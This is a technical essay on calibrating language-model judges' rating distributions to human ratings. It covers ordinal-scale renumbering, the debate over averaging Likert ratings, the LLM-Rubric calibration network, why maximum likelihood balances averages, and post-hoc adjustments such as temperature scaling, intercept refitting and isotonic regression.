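Medical researchers already make such plots. *Development and External Validation of Partial Proportional Odds Risk Prediction Models*, which predicts cancer stage at diagnosis, draws a separate calibration curve for each split of stages I to IV into earlier and later stages. The practice isn't long established, though. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues noted in *Risk prediction with discrete ordinal outcomes* (2020) that there was little research on calibration for ordered categories.

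### Rare low ratings

The worst ratings are often rare, so a system can have a small absolute calibration error and still give useless probabilities for them. Suppose judges rate 2% of conversations a 1. A system that always assigns zero probability to a 1 has a smECE of 0.02 for that rating, well under a limit of 0.05, but it never flags a bad conversation. A system that gives every conversation a 6% probability of a 1 has a smECE of 0.04, which is also under the limit. Over 10,000 conversations, it predicts 600 ratings of 1 when judges would give 200.

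The ratio of the predicted share to the observed share is more informative here, but estimating it takes a lot of data. If 2% of the 741 ratings in Hashemi and colleagues' training set were 1s, there would be about 15 of them, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from roughly 1% to 3%. Measuring a share of 2% to within a tenth of its value takes about 19,000 independent ratings.

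### Changing the numbers on the scale

Because the mean depends on the spacing of the ratings, renumbering them can change which of two texts has the higher expected score. Suppose text A is certain to receive a 3, and text B receives a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7. B has the higher expected score, 3.1 against 3.0. Now suppose the step from 3 to 4 is a little smaller than the other two, and the evaluator renumbers the levels as 1, 2.1, 3.2 and 4. A then has the higher expected score, 3.2 against 3.1. The probability of a rating in the lowest two levels is 0 for A and 0.3 for B under either numbering.

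With unequal steps, the identity for the mean still holds if each tail probability is multiplied by the size of the step above it:

m = 4 − 1.1·F(1) − 1.1·F(2) − 0.8·F(3).

If one text's tail probabilities are no higher than another's at any level, and lower at some level, then its mean is higher under every increasing numbering. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance, and Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that it is also necessary. Texts A and B don't meet it, because B is more likely to get a 2 or lower and A is more likely to get a 3 or lower.

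Renumbering changes the value of the mean but need not make it biased. Resin and colleagues prove that any increasing renumbering preserves marginal, threshold and full calibration. By the rule for fixed functions, a marginally calibrated system's expected score is therefore unbiased under every numbering. A system that is unbiased only because its errors cancel can become biased when the ratings are renumbered. For example, a system that always predicts a 2 is unbiased if judges give 1s and 3s equally often. If the 3 is renumbered as a 4, the human ratings average 2.5 while the system still predicts 2.

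### The objection to averaging ratings

Many methodologists object to averaging ratings on an ordered scale, often called a Likert scale. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human–computer interaction research, argues that these ratings carry no information about the distance between steps, so their average has no meaningful interpretation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, make the same point about ratings of machine-written text. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equally spaced and only one justified doing so.

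They also prove that averages can mislead even when the steps are equal, because ratings are rounded. Suppose a judge perceives quality on a scale from 0 to 5 and rounds it up to a whole number. One system writes texts of quality 2.1 and 3.1 equally often, which the judge rates 3 and 4. Another always writes texts of quality 2.9, which the judge rates 3. The first system has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, but the lower average quality, 2.6 against 2.9. This reversal can happen only when the two average qualities differ by less than one step.

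Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had annotators judge stories written by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3. Averaging ratings on a five-point scale recovered only two of the five preferences the researchers expected. Asking annotators how likely they were to prefer one system to another recovered all five. But this changed the question as well as the calculation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from averaging.

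*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports mean ratings and defends the practice by citing methodologists who consider standard statistics for Likert scales "perfectly appropriate". Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) provide better evidence in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They asked people in the US and the UK to place the points of a life-satisfaction scale on a line according to how far apart the points felt. People's steps were unequal, but usually not by much. The average unevenness was 0.17, where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step takes up the whole scale.

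Modest inequality can still reverse a result. The renumbering that put text A ahead of text B scores only 0.10 on this measure. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About a quarter changed sign under some plausible renumbering, and about 60% did if any increasing renumbering was allowed.

Rubric levels may be less evenly spaced than the levels of life-satisfaction scales. On the conciseness question in *LLM-RUBRIC*, the four levels mean that all, more than half, at most half or none of the responses could have been shorter. Taking the middle of each range gives 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%, so the middle step is twice as large as the other two. This spacing has a score of 0.25.

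Chen and colleagues recommend the median. Renumbering the ratings can't reverse the order of two texts' medians, but the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. It is 3 for text A and 4 for text B, even though B has a 30% chance of a 1.

The objection is about what an average rating means, and it doesn't affect the proof that the expected score matches that average. It matters most when two averages are close and the distributions have different shapes, as with texts A and B. An evaluator can check whether it matters by comparing the two texts' tail probabilities at every level. If one text has the higher tail probability at all of them, the choice of numbers for the levels can't change which text has the higher mean.

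## How the probabilities are fitted to human ratings

The results so far apply to predictions that already match human ratings in some sense, which a language model's own probabilities may not do. If GPT-3.5 gives the token "3" a probability of 0.4, it would write "3" in about 40% of its answers to that prompt. OpenAI trained the model to predict text and then to give useful answers, without involving the annotators who later rated conversations about Azure. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its average rating to equal theirs. Hashemi and colleagues found that its raw expected scores for satisfaction were less accurate than a constant prediction, and their calibration network is meant to correct this.

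### What raw rating probabilities depend on

Raw probabilities depend partly on things other than the quality of the text, such as how readily a model writes a particular digit. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for a random whole number within the rating scale, using ten wordings of the request. A model with no tendency towards particular digits would give each of them the same probability. The researchers measured how far each model departed from this and corrected its ratings accordingly. They multiplied the probability of each rating y by

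(equal share ÷ probability of y in the random-number prompts)^λ

and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They chose the exponent λ, between 0.1 and 1, on a small set of texts with human scores. One version of the method also put the instructions for the rating task into the random-number prompt.

With that version, the mean squared error on news summaries, averaged over the five models, fell from 2.15 to 1.02. On ratings of chatbot responses, it fell only from 1.75 to 1.69. Without the correction, Llama-3.1-8B had a mean squared error of 9.12 on a task where people score the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Always answering 2.5 would have done better, because that answer can never be off by more than 2.5, so its mean squared error can't exceed 6.25.

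The answer format also affects how accurate the probabilities are. Porcedda built a dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, in which the correct probability of each proposition is known. Its 365 items are made from 92 problems, ranging from plainly stated probabilities to repeated use of Bayes' rule. Given the same information each time, Jev assessed every proposition in three formats: a yes-or-no judgement, a choice between "True" and "False", and the ten-level scale described earlier. Averaged over ten runs per item, its probabilities were off by 0.08 in the yes-or-no format, 0.11 on the scale and 0.24 in the choice between "True" and "False", where they were mostly too high.

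Sys1Cal-v1 contains no human ratings, so it can't show how far Jev would be from the average human rating. But if changing the format can move a probability this much when arithmetic determines the right answer, an evaluator shouldn't expect the raw probabilities on a rubric to be right by default.

### Better rankings without smaller bias

Many reported improvements in LLM judges are improvements in ranking. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the mean rating did better than the most likely rating at picking the preferred response from a pair. A judge got one point for picking the right response and half a point for a tie. On the 2,985 pairs of the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-4o without a written explanation scored 84.0% with the most likely rating and 88.0% with the mean. The most likely ratings were tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean scored 72%, compared with 50%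 for a tie. Those pairs therefore account for 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

So the mean did better almost entirely because it breaks ties, and that doesn't show that its scores are less biased.

The same applies to their result on step-by-step reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B explained itself before rating, the accuracy of its mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while that of its most likely rating fell only from 72.2% to 69.6%. An explanation narrows the distribution, as noted earlier, so the mean carries little information beyond the most likely rating. Accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether an explanation also moves the average rating closer to or further from the human average.

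A judge's scores can become more consistent with its direct comparisons and still be too low. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) ask a judge for ratings on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, take the expected score and convert it back to the original scale. They then count how often these scores conflict with the same judge's direct comparisons of two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. But the paper's printed formula multiplies each score by the ratio of the two ranges without lining up their lower ends. Going from 1–100 to 1–5, a score of 100 becomes 100 × 4/99 = 4.04 instead of 5. Every score is 0.96 points too low, but the number of conflicts doesn't change because all scores shift by the same amount.

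Asato and colleagues report rank correlation and squared error separately, and their correction doesn't always improve both. On a task about how closely two sentences are related, it cut the mean squared error of a judge called Prometheus from 2.16 to 0.97 but left its rank correlation almost unchanged (0.703 before, 0.701 after). On the sentence-similarity task, it raised the same judge's rank correlation from 0.770 to 0.789 but also raised its squared error from 1.55 to 1.73.

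The correction can lower squared error without reducing bias, by changing only how spread out the scores are. Removing bias reliably requires fitting the probabilities to human ratings.

### The calibration network

Hashemi and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. For each conversation, their calibration network receives the model's probabilities for the possible answers to all nine questions. Eight questions have four possible answers and one has three, so the input is 35 numbers. If a conversation has no references, the researchers skip the four questions about citations and enter zeros for their probabilities.

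Call this list of numbers x. To predict the answers of judge a, the network computes

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

probabilities for question i = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂]).

The first line computes several weighted sums of the inputs and applies a fixed curve, σ, to each. The notation [1; x] means the list x with a 1 placed in front, which adds a constant, called an intercept, to each sum. The second line does the same with the results of the first. These two steps are the network's hidden layers, and without the curve they would reduce to a single weighted sum.

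The third line computes a score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are s(1) to s(4), the probability of rating y is

exp(s(y)) ÷ [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + exp(s(3)) + exp(s(4))].

Each set of weights has a part shared by all judges (W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ) and a part specific to judge a (W₁ᵃ, W₂ᵃ and Vᵢᵃ). The network can therefore learn what all judges have in common from the whole dataset and adjust it for each judge.

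The network is small by current standards but large for its data. Hashemi and colleagues tried hidden layers with between 10 and 100 units. Even with 10 units in each, the formulas give 855 shared weights and another 855 for each of the 24 judges, over 21,000 in total. The training data contain at most 741 × 9 = 6,669 answers. (This count assumes that W₁ takes all 35 inputs. The dimensions printed in the paper allow for only nine, which looks like a slip.)

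Training maximises the likelihood, the probability the network assigns to the ratings people chose. In practice, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to each rating. If a judge gives a 3 and the network assigned that rating a probability of 0.40, the answer contributes log 0.40 = −0.92 to the sum. With a probability of 0.10, it would contribute −2.30.

The network is trained in two phases. In the first, it learns to predict the answers to all nine questions, which helps it find useful hidden features. In the second, it continues training to predict only overall satisfaction. Each phase lasts between 5 and 50 passes through the data, with the number chosen by cross-validation to maximize the likelihood of held-out satisfaction ratings. Hashemi and colleagues found that leaving out either phase made predictions on real conversations less accurate, and that leaving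 out the judge-specific weights reduced accuracy more than leaving out either phase.

An alternative was to train a network to output the expected score directly by minimising squared error. This was slightly less accurate in pilot experiments and would not have given tail probabilities.

### Why maximum likelihood removes bias

Appendix K attributes the network's good calibration to its training objective. The intercepts in the last layer are enough to show exactly how the objective calibrates the average.

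Take the satisfaction question and n training ratings. For the i-th of them, let yᵢ be the human rating, sᵢ(y) the network's score for rating y, and pᵢ(y) the resulting probability. The log-likelihood is

sum over i of { sᵢ(yᵢ) − log[exp(sᵢ(1)) + … + exp(sᵢ(4))] }.

Let b(y) be the intercept for rating y. Raising b(y) by a tiny amount raises sᵢ(y) by the same amount for every text. The first term then grows for each text that a judge rated y, and the logarithm grows by pᵢ(y) times that amount for every text. If N(y) is the number of texts rated y, the log-likelihood changes at the rate

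N(y) − [p₁(y) + … + pₙ(y)].

Suppose 30 of 100 texts received a 4 and the network's probabilities for a 4 add up to only 25. The rate is +5, so raising the intercept makes the data more likely. At the maximum, the rate must be zero for every rating, which means that

p₁(y) + … + pₙ(y) = N(y).

Over the training data, the predicted probabilities of each rating add up to the number of times people gave that rating. Dividing both by n gives marginal calibration on this data, which implies that the expected score and tail probabilities are unbiased, as shown above.

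The argument holds even if the hidden layers are badly trained and the likelihood is below its overall maximum, as long as no change to the four intercepts would raise it. It also holds for each judge separately, because the judge-specific part of the last layer has its own intercepts, and changing judge a's intercepts affects only the predictions for that judge. At the optimum, the probabilities for judge a's ratings therefore add up to judge a's counts. A network with only shared intercepts would get the total right but could overestimate one judge's ratings and underestimate another's.

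The equality depends on both the training scheme and the choice of softmax. The second phase of training uses only satisfaction ratings, so the equality applies only to satisfaction, not to the other eight questions. Hashemi and colleagues would fine-tune the network again on each question they wanted to report. They also sketch an alternative output layer for ordered ratings, in which the network predicts a position on a line and learned cut-offs divide the line into ratings. This model needs fewer weights, but the intercepts no longer enter the likelihood as simply, so the exact equality is lost.

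### Early stopping and the balance property

Insurers call this equality the balance property, and they have studied it because premiums that are too low on average can't cover the claims. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, by Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021), traces its history. In the 1960s, North American actuaries set prices so that predicted and actual claims matched in total and within each risk class, such as an age group. In the late 1980s, researchers found that a standard family of regression models does this automatically if the model has an intercept and a suitable link between its scores and its predictions. The last layer of the calibration network, with softmax and an intercept for each judge, has the same structure, with judges in place of risk classes.

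When insurers moved to neural networks and boosted decision trees, predicted total claims no longer matched the actual total. Charpentier and colleagues write that such models generally underestimate total claims by a significant amount, even on their training data. They cite earlier work by the actuary Mario Wüthrich, who attributes this to early stopping.

Early stopping means ending training before the likelihood reaches its maximum, so that a flexible network doesn't memorise its training data. *LLM-RUBRIC* does this by limiting the number of passes through the data. The rate in the derivation may not have reached zero by then. For example, suppose a network has only four intercepts, all starting at 0, and the training ratings are 5% 1s, 15% 2s, 45% 3s and 35% 4s, with an average of 3.10. Initially each rating has a probability of 25%, so the expected score is 2.50. It rises to 2.65 after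 one training step of size 1 and to 2.75 after two. Stopping after the second step leaves the expected score 0.35 points too low, even on the training data.

Penalties on large weights, another common protection against memorising, have a similar effect. If the training objective subtracts (λ/2) × b(y)² for each intercept, the condition at the optimum becomes

N(y) − [p₁(y) + … + pₙ(y)] = λ × b(y).

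The gap is larger for ratings whose intercepts have to be far from zero. Leaving the intercepts out of the penalty restores the equality.

The usual repair is simple. In *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) predict the final cost of insurance claims with small neural networks and early stopping. After training, they multiply every prediction by

total of the target values ÷ total of the network's predictions,

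both taken over the training data, so that the totals agree. They consider this step crucial, partly because each of their networks learns from the predictions of an earlier one and would inherit its bias.

Their results also show that the repair guarantees little for new cases. They tested the method on 66,639 accident claims whose final costs were already known. It predicted total outstanding payments of 19,437, which is 1.5% below the true total of 19,735. But for one accident year it predicted 173, when the true figure was 353.

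A human rating scale needs a slightly different correction because multiplying the expected score can push it past the top rating. For example, multiplying 3.8 by 1.1 gives 4.18 on a scale that ends at 4. Changing the intercepts keeps the expected score within the scale because the result is still a distribution over the ratings 1 to 4.

Even perfect balance on the training data leaves sampling error. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and the average judge rated 31 conversations. A mean of 31 such ratings has a standard error of about 0.15 points, compared with 0.03 for all 741 if one treats them as independent. A network that explains part of the variation can reduce this error somewhat, but it still estimates each judge's own intercept from few ratings.

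New texts may also come from a different population. Judges rated their satisfaction with synthetic conversations at 2.3 on average when the assistant had no access to documents. When they talked to that assistant themselves, the average was 2.7. If the inputs don't reflect this difference, intercepts fitted to the synthetic conversations will be wrong for the real ones.

### When no adjustment lowers the loss

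The intercept argument covers only averages over all texts, or over all texts rated by one judge. A stronger result about proper losses gives conditions under which a predictor is calibrated at each level of its predictions. A loss is a measure of prediction error. It is proper if, when an event has probability q, predicting q gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher expected loss.

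The log loss (minus the log-likelihood) and the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0) are both strictly proper, but the absolute difference is not. If an event has a 70% chance and the predicted probability is p, the expected absolute difference is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 1, so a system trained to minimize it would learn to predict 1 instead of 0.7.

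Training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are in class 0, spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are in class 1, spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 50% from −1 to 1, where the classes overlap. The fitted curve rises through this region, so its predictions are too low on the left and too high on the right. The predictions are still right on average because logistic regression has an intercept.

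The model in this example could improve if its outputs were adjusted. Błasiok and colleagues prove the general result that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss. To see why, suppose that 40% of the texts given a 30% probability of a 4 receive a 4. Replacing 0.30 with 0.40 lowers the expected squared loss on those texts by (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01. If the shares already match the predictions, then by the definition of a proper loss, no replacement can lower the expected loss for any group.

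They also prove a version for predictors that are only nearly calibrated. It concerns gentle adjustments, which change two nearby predictions by nearly the same amount. If no gentle adjustment can lower the squared loss by more than g, then a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most √g. The average bias of the probability can't exceed √g either, because if the predictions are too high by e on average, subtracting e from all of them lowers the squared loss by at least e². So if the largest possible improvement is 0.0025, the average probability is off by at most 0.05. For the log loss, an improvement of at most 0.005 gives the same limit. If this limit holds for each of the four ratings, the expected score is biased by at most 0.20 points, as in the calculation for smECE.

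Błasiok and colleagues think that this explains why large neural networks are often well calibrated. A few more layers can easily make a gentle adjustment to a network's output, so a well-trained network should already include any such adjustment that would improve its predictions. They present this as a plausible explanation, not a theorem about real training.

Calibration also depends on the loss on new data. A network that sees a vast amount of data once has nearly the same loss on old and new examples. Earlier image classifiers made many passes over small datasets, fitted them almost perfectly, and were overconfident on new images. The calibration network is more like those classifiers, because it trains on 741 sets of ratings with up to 50 passes per phase. Hashemi and colleagues chose the number of passes by held-out likelihood, which drops when a network becomes overconfident. That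 makes a large calibration error unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so they were right to check with reliability diagrams.

### Training for discrimination first

Choosing the stopping point by held-out loss also has a drawback. The loss has two parts, calibration error and refinement error, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that they reach their minimums at different times. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible adjustment of the outputs, and it corresponds to uncertainty minus discrimination in the earlier split of the squared error.

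Late in training, a network typically becomes overconfident on new data while it is still learning to tell cases apart, so its calibration error rises as its refinement error falls. The sum of the two errors is lowest at a point where neither is at its minimum.

Berta and colleagues propose stopping training when the refinement error is lowest and recalibrating the model afterwards. To estimate the refinement error, they recalibrate the outputs on a validation set after every training pass and record the remaining loss. They prove that, with ideal recalibration and unlimited data, this loss equals the refinement error for any number of categories. This extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues from two outcomes to a whole distribution over ratings.

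They tested the proposal on image classifiers and 196 tabular datasets. It lowered the final loss on most tables with at least 10,000 rows, but the results for small datasets were noisier and less clear. A rubric dataset with a few hundred ratings is much smaller than that. They used 16% of each table for validation. The same share of the *LLM-RUBRIC* data would be about 119 sets of ratings, so random variation could easily determine which pass looks best.

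The proposal also makes the final adjustment more important. A system that stops without regard to calibration may have any amount of bias, and only some of the common adjustments remove it.

### Adjusting the outputs afterwards

Temperature scaling is the most popular adjustment for neural networks, and the one Berta and colleagues mainly use. It raises each probability to a power β and rescales:

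new p(y) = p(y)^β ÷ [p(1)^β + … + p(4)^β].

A β below 1 flattens the distribution and a β above 1 sharpens it. The fitted β is the value that minimises the log loss on held-out data. The method needs little data because it fits only one number, and it never changes which rating is most likely.

But it can create bias where there was almost none. In the earlier collection, every text has a 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% chance of receiving a 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a system puts 97% of its probability on one rating and 1% on each of the others. Across the collection, the most probable rating is a 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the same proportions, but it is unrelated to the rating a judge gives. The system's expected scores average 2.88, very close to the human average of 2.90.

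The system is badly overconfident, since its most probable rating is correct in only 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 30% of cases. Temperature scaling corrects this by giving that rating a probability of 30% and each of the others 23.3%. This reduces the log loss from 3.23 to 1.38, but it also lowers the average expected score to 2.53. The score falls because the scaling pulls every distribution towards equal probabilities, whose mean is 2.5, while people in this example give more high ratings than low ones.

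Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error in a simplified model with two equally common classes, but it also needs an intercept when one class is more common.

Refitting the intercepts corrects the average directly. One multiplies the probability of each rating by its own constant, rescales the results to sum to 1, and chooses the constants by maximum likelihood on human ratings. By the derivation above, the predicted share of every rating then matches the observed share in those data. The correction for random-number tendencies has the same form, but its constants come mainly from the model's behaviour on random-number prompts, so it won't necessarily bring the average closer to the human average.

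Multiplying each rating's probability by its human share divided by its average predicted share, then rescaling, is simpler than fitting, but the resulting averages generally don't match the human shares. Suppose ratings are either low or high, and people rate 60% of texts low. The model gives "low" a probability of 10% for half of the texts and 50% for the other half, for an average of 30%. The shortcut doubles the probability of "low" and multiplies that of "high" by 0.4/0.7. After rescaling, the probabilities of "low" in the two groups are 28% and 78%, which average 53% instead of 60%. Asato and colleagues tested a method based on this ratio, called Distribution Calibration. It lowered the average squared error on three of their four tasks but raised it from 1.75 to 2.43 on ratings of chatbot responses.

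Fitting new intercepts alone doesn't correct overconfidence. In the example with 97% favourites, it would bring the average to exactly 2.90 but leave nearly all the probability on one rating. Fitting a temperature and intercepts together corrects both the average and the overconfidence. In the same example, it would give every text the distribution 10%, 20%, 40%, 30%, which is the best possible result when the favourites carry no information.

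Isotonic regression, by contrast, replaces the expected scores themselves with values that are as close as possible to the human ratings but never decrease as the original score rises. Suppose five texts have expected scores of 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.6 and receive ratings of 2, 1, 3, 4 and 3. The first two ratings are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and gives both texts 1.5. It gives the last two texts 3.5 for the same reason. The new scores are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 3.5 and 3.5. They add up to 13, as the ratings do, whereas the original scores added up to 14.2.

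Isotonic recalibration has no settings to choose. As Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023) explain in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, each new score is the average rating of the texts that share it, so the new scores are mean-calibrated and unbiased on the data used for fitting. The method relies on the original scores ranking the texts correctly, because it can give texts with different scores the same new score but can't reverse their order.

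Noise also reduces the number of distinct scores. In one of the paper's simulations with 100 observations, the method produced 46 distinct values, but only 13 with ten times as much noise. Human ratings are noisy, so many texts would get the same score. The method also does not estimate tail probabilities. An evaluator could apply it to each tail probability separately, but the results might contradict each other, with "2 or lower" less likely than "1 or lower" for some text.

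On a four-point scale, the adjustments compare as follows.

| Adjustment | Numbers to fit | What matches on the fitting data | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to the expected score | 1 | Average rating | Wrong shares of individual ratings; scores outside the scale |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Overall level of confidence | Bias in the average, which can even grow |
| New intercepts | 3 | Share of each rating, so also the average and every tail probability | Over- or underconfidence |
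| Temperature and intercepts together | 4 | Both of the above | Errors that depend on the text or the score |
| Isotonic regression on the expected score | One per level | Average rating overall and at each new score | Wrong order; tail probabilities |

New intercepts are the natural choice for an evaluator who wants only an unbiased average, because they need little data and also correct the tail probabilities. The expected scores of individual texts may still be wrong. Charpentier and colleagues similarly criticize insurers who revise only the intercept, because some groups of customers then pay too much and others too little, even though the total is right. Their remedy, which resembles isotonic regression, replaces each prediction with the average outcome among cases with similar predictions.

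Any of these adjustments should use ratings that weren't used to train the network. An overfitted network may already look balanced and well ordered on its training data, which would leave the adjustment nothing to correct.

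## Which human judge the distribution predicts

Fitting a language model to human ratings brings its average rating close to the human average, but people often disagree about the same text. The model's predicted distribution can describe the rating of one particular judge, the rating of a judge drawn at random from a pool, or the average of several judges' ratings. A model that is unbiased for one of these targets can be wrong about another.

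### One judge, a random judge or an average

Suppose a pool has two judges, Ann and Ben, who each rate half of the texts in a collection. For every text, their ratings have the following probabilities.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | 2 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Drawn at random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

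A system that predicts the last row for every text is fully calibrated for a judge drawn at random. But its expected score is 0.5 too high for Ann and 0.5 too low for Ben, and its tail probability of 0.3 is wrong for both.

The system also becomes biased for the pool if the mix of judges changes. If Ben rates 80% of the next batch, the human ratings average 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 3.2, and the expected score is 0.3 too low even though both judges rate as before. Separate unbiased predictions for Ann and Ben would remain unbiased under any mix. They would also be more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.64 instead of 0.89, because they remove the 0.25 of variance that comes from the gap between the two judges' means.

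An average of several ratings has the same mean as a single random rating, but extreme values are less likely. Suppose 30% of judges give a text a 1 and 70% give it a 4. One rating is 2 or lower with probability 0.30. The mean of three independent ratings is 2 or lower only if at least two of them are 1s, which has probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

The mean over the whole pool is always 3.1, so it is never 2 or lower. All three targets have an expected value of 3.1. An evaluator with only averaged ratings can therefore check expected scores, but not tail probabilities for single ratings.

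The figure of 0.216 assumes that the three ratings are independent. Suppose the text may contain a serious mistake that the system can't detect but every judge would notice. If the chance of a mistake is 30%, the system should again predict a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7. But now the judges always agree, so their mean is 2 or lower with probability 0.3. Hashemi and colleagues treat judges' ratings as independent given the text. They acknowledge that their network's errors are probably correlated across judges, because all its predictions for a text come from the same language model answers.

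In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), Baan, Fernández and colleagues distinguish two readings of a predicted distribution, which correspond to these two cases. A 30% probability can mean that 30% of people would choose an answer, or that the model has a 30% chance of being right. They argue that one distribution can't represent both well, so they would use it for variation among people and estimate the model's errors separately.

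### Why LLM-Rubric models each judge

Hashemi and colleagues give three reasons why reasonable judges differ. Judges may like different properties of a text, weigh those properties differently in an overall assessment, or express the same assessment with different numbers. The researchers plotted the satisfaction ratings of each judge who had rated at least 30 conversations, and the distributions differ so much that no single prediction could match them all.

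For each judge plotted, the distribution of actual ratings looks similar to the network's average predicted distribution for that judge on held-out conversations. If the two matched exactly, the expected score would be unbiased for that judge. These plots are more informative about individual judges than the pooled diagrams in Appendix K. However, the comparison is visual, with no numerical estimate of each judge's bias, and it leaves out judges who rated fewer conversations.

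Judges seem to differ in what they value as well as in how they use the rating scale. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network each judge's true answers to the other eight questions but removed the judge-specific weights. They then adjusted the scores separately for each judge with isotonic regression, which can correct for how a judge uses the scale but can't reverse the order of any two texts. This reversed most of the increase in RMSE but recovered only a third to a half of the lost linear correlation.

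Information about who gave each rating also helps the network learn about the texts. Suppose a conversation gets low ratings from the language model but high ratings from its three annotators. If those annotators rate every conversation generously, the network can attribute the high ratings to their generosity and still predict low ratings from other judges.

But an evaluator usually needs one score per text, so someone has to decide whose opinions count. Hashemi and colleagues propose averaging the predicted scores over a fixed set of trusted judges, such as people with more training or more time. A "judge" could also be a group that reaches a verdict after discussion. If the predicted score is unbiased for every judge, the average is an unbiased prediction of their average rating, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The same is true of a weighted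 average.

Combining judges' expected scores doesn't always give the expected value of their combined ratings. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that lawyers searching for relevant documents might use the highest predicted score instead of the mean, so that they review anything at least one judge would consider relevant. Suppose two judges independently give a document a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7. Each judge's expected score is 3.1, so the higher expected score is also 3.1, but the higher of the two actual ratings averages 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 4 = 3.73.

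An average also hides disagreement between judges, since predicted scores of 2 and 4 have the same average as two 3s. Hashemi and colleagues would therefore let developers see the prediction for each judge as well.

### A judge with no ratings in the training data

If the training data has no ratings from a judge, the judge-specific weights are zero and the network uses only the shared weights. Hashemi and colleagues expect this to give a reasonable prediction, particularly if the inputs include information about the judge.

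But maximum likelihood doesn't make that prediction unbiased. If we add 1 to the shared intercept for a rating of 4 and subtract 1 from every known judge's own intercept for that rating, the predictions for known judges stay the same, and so does the likelihood. For a new judge, however, a prediction of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 would change to about 0.07, 0.13, 0.26, 0.54, raising the expected score from 2.9 to 3.3. The training ratings can't determine which version is right, so the prediction for a new judge depends on where the weights started and when training stopped.

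Averaging the predicted distributions of the known judges is safer. If new judges come from the same population, this average is roughly unbiased for them as a group, but it can still be wrong for each of them. If judges' mean ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a new judge's mean typically differs from the population mean by about half a point. Estimating the population mean from 24 judges adds an error of only about 0.1 points.

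A few ratings from the new judge help a lot. If single ratings scatter around a judge's mean with a standard deviation of 0.8, the best correction after n ratings is the judge's average deviation from the prediction, multiplied by

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.64/n).

The factor is 0.28 after one rating and 0.80 after ten.

The tests in *LLM-RUBRIC* don't measure accuracy for new judges. The cross-validation held out conversations but not judges, and the 13 people who rated real conversations were among the original 24 judges.

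### Calibration to a majority vote

Many datasets keep only the most common of several people's answers, and researchers then measure calibration against that majority label. Baan et al. (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes no sense where people genuinely disagree.

An oracle that knows the exact distribution of human answers to every item can still appear miscalibrated under the usual measure. Suppose that, for every text, 60% of people give a 3 and 40% give a 2, and the oracle predicts exactly that. Its most likely answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence is only 60%, and the measure reports a calibration error of 0.40. To remove this error, the oracle would have to predict a 3 with certainty, which would misrepresent what people think.

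The researchers tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one part of the dataset, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the human distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

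Majority labels can also bias an expected score. If 30% of judges give a 1 and 70% give a 4, a system calibrated to the majority label would have an expected score of 4, although the judges' mean rating is 3.1.

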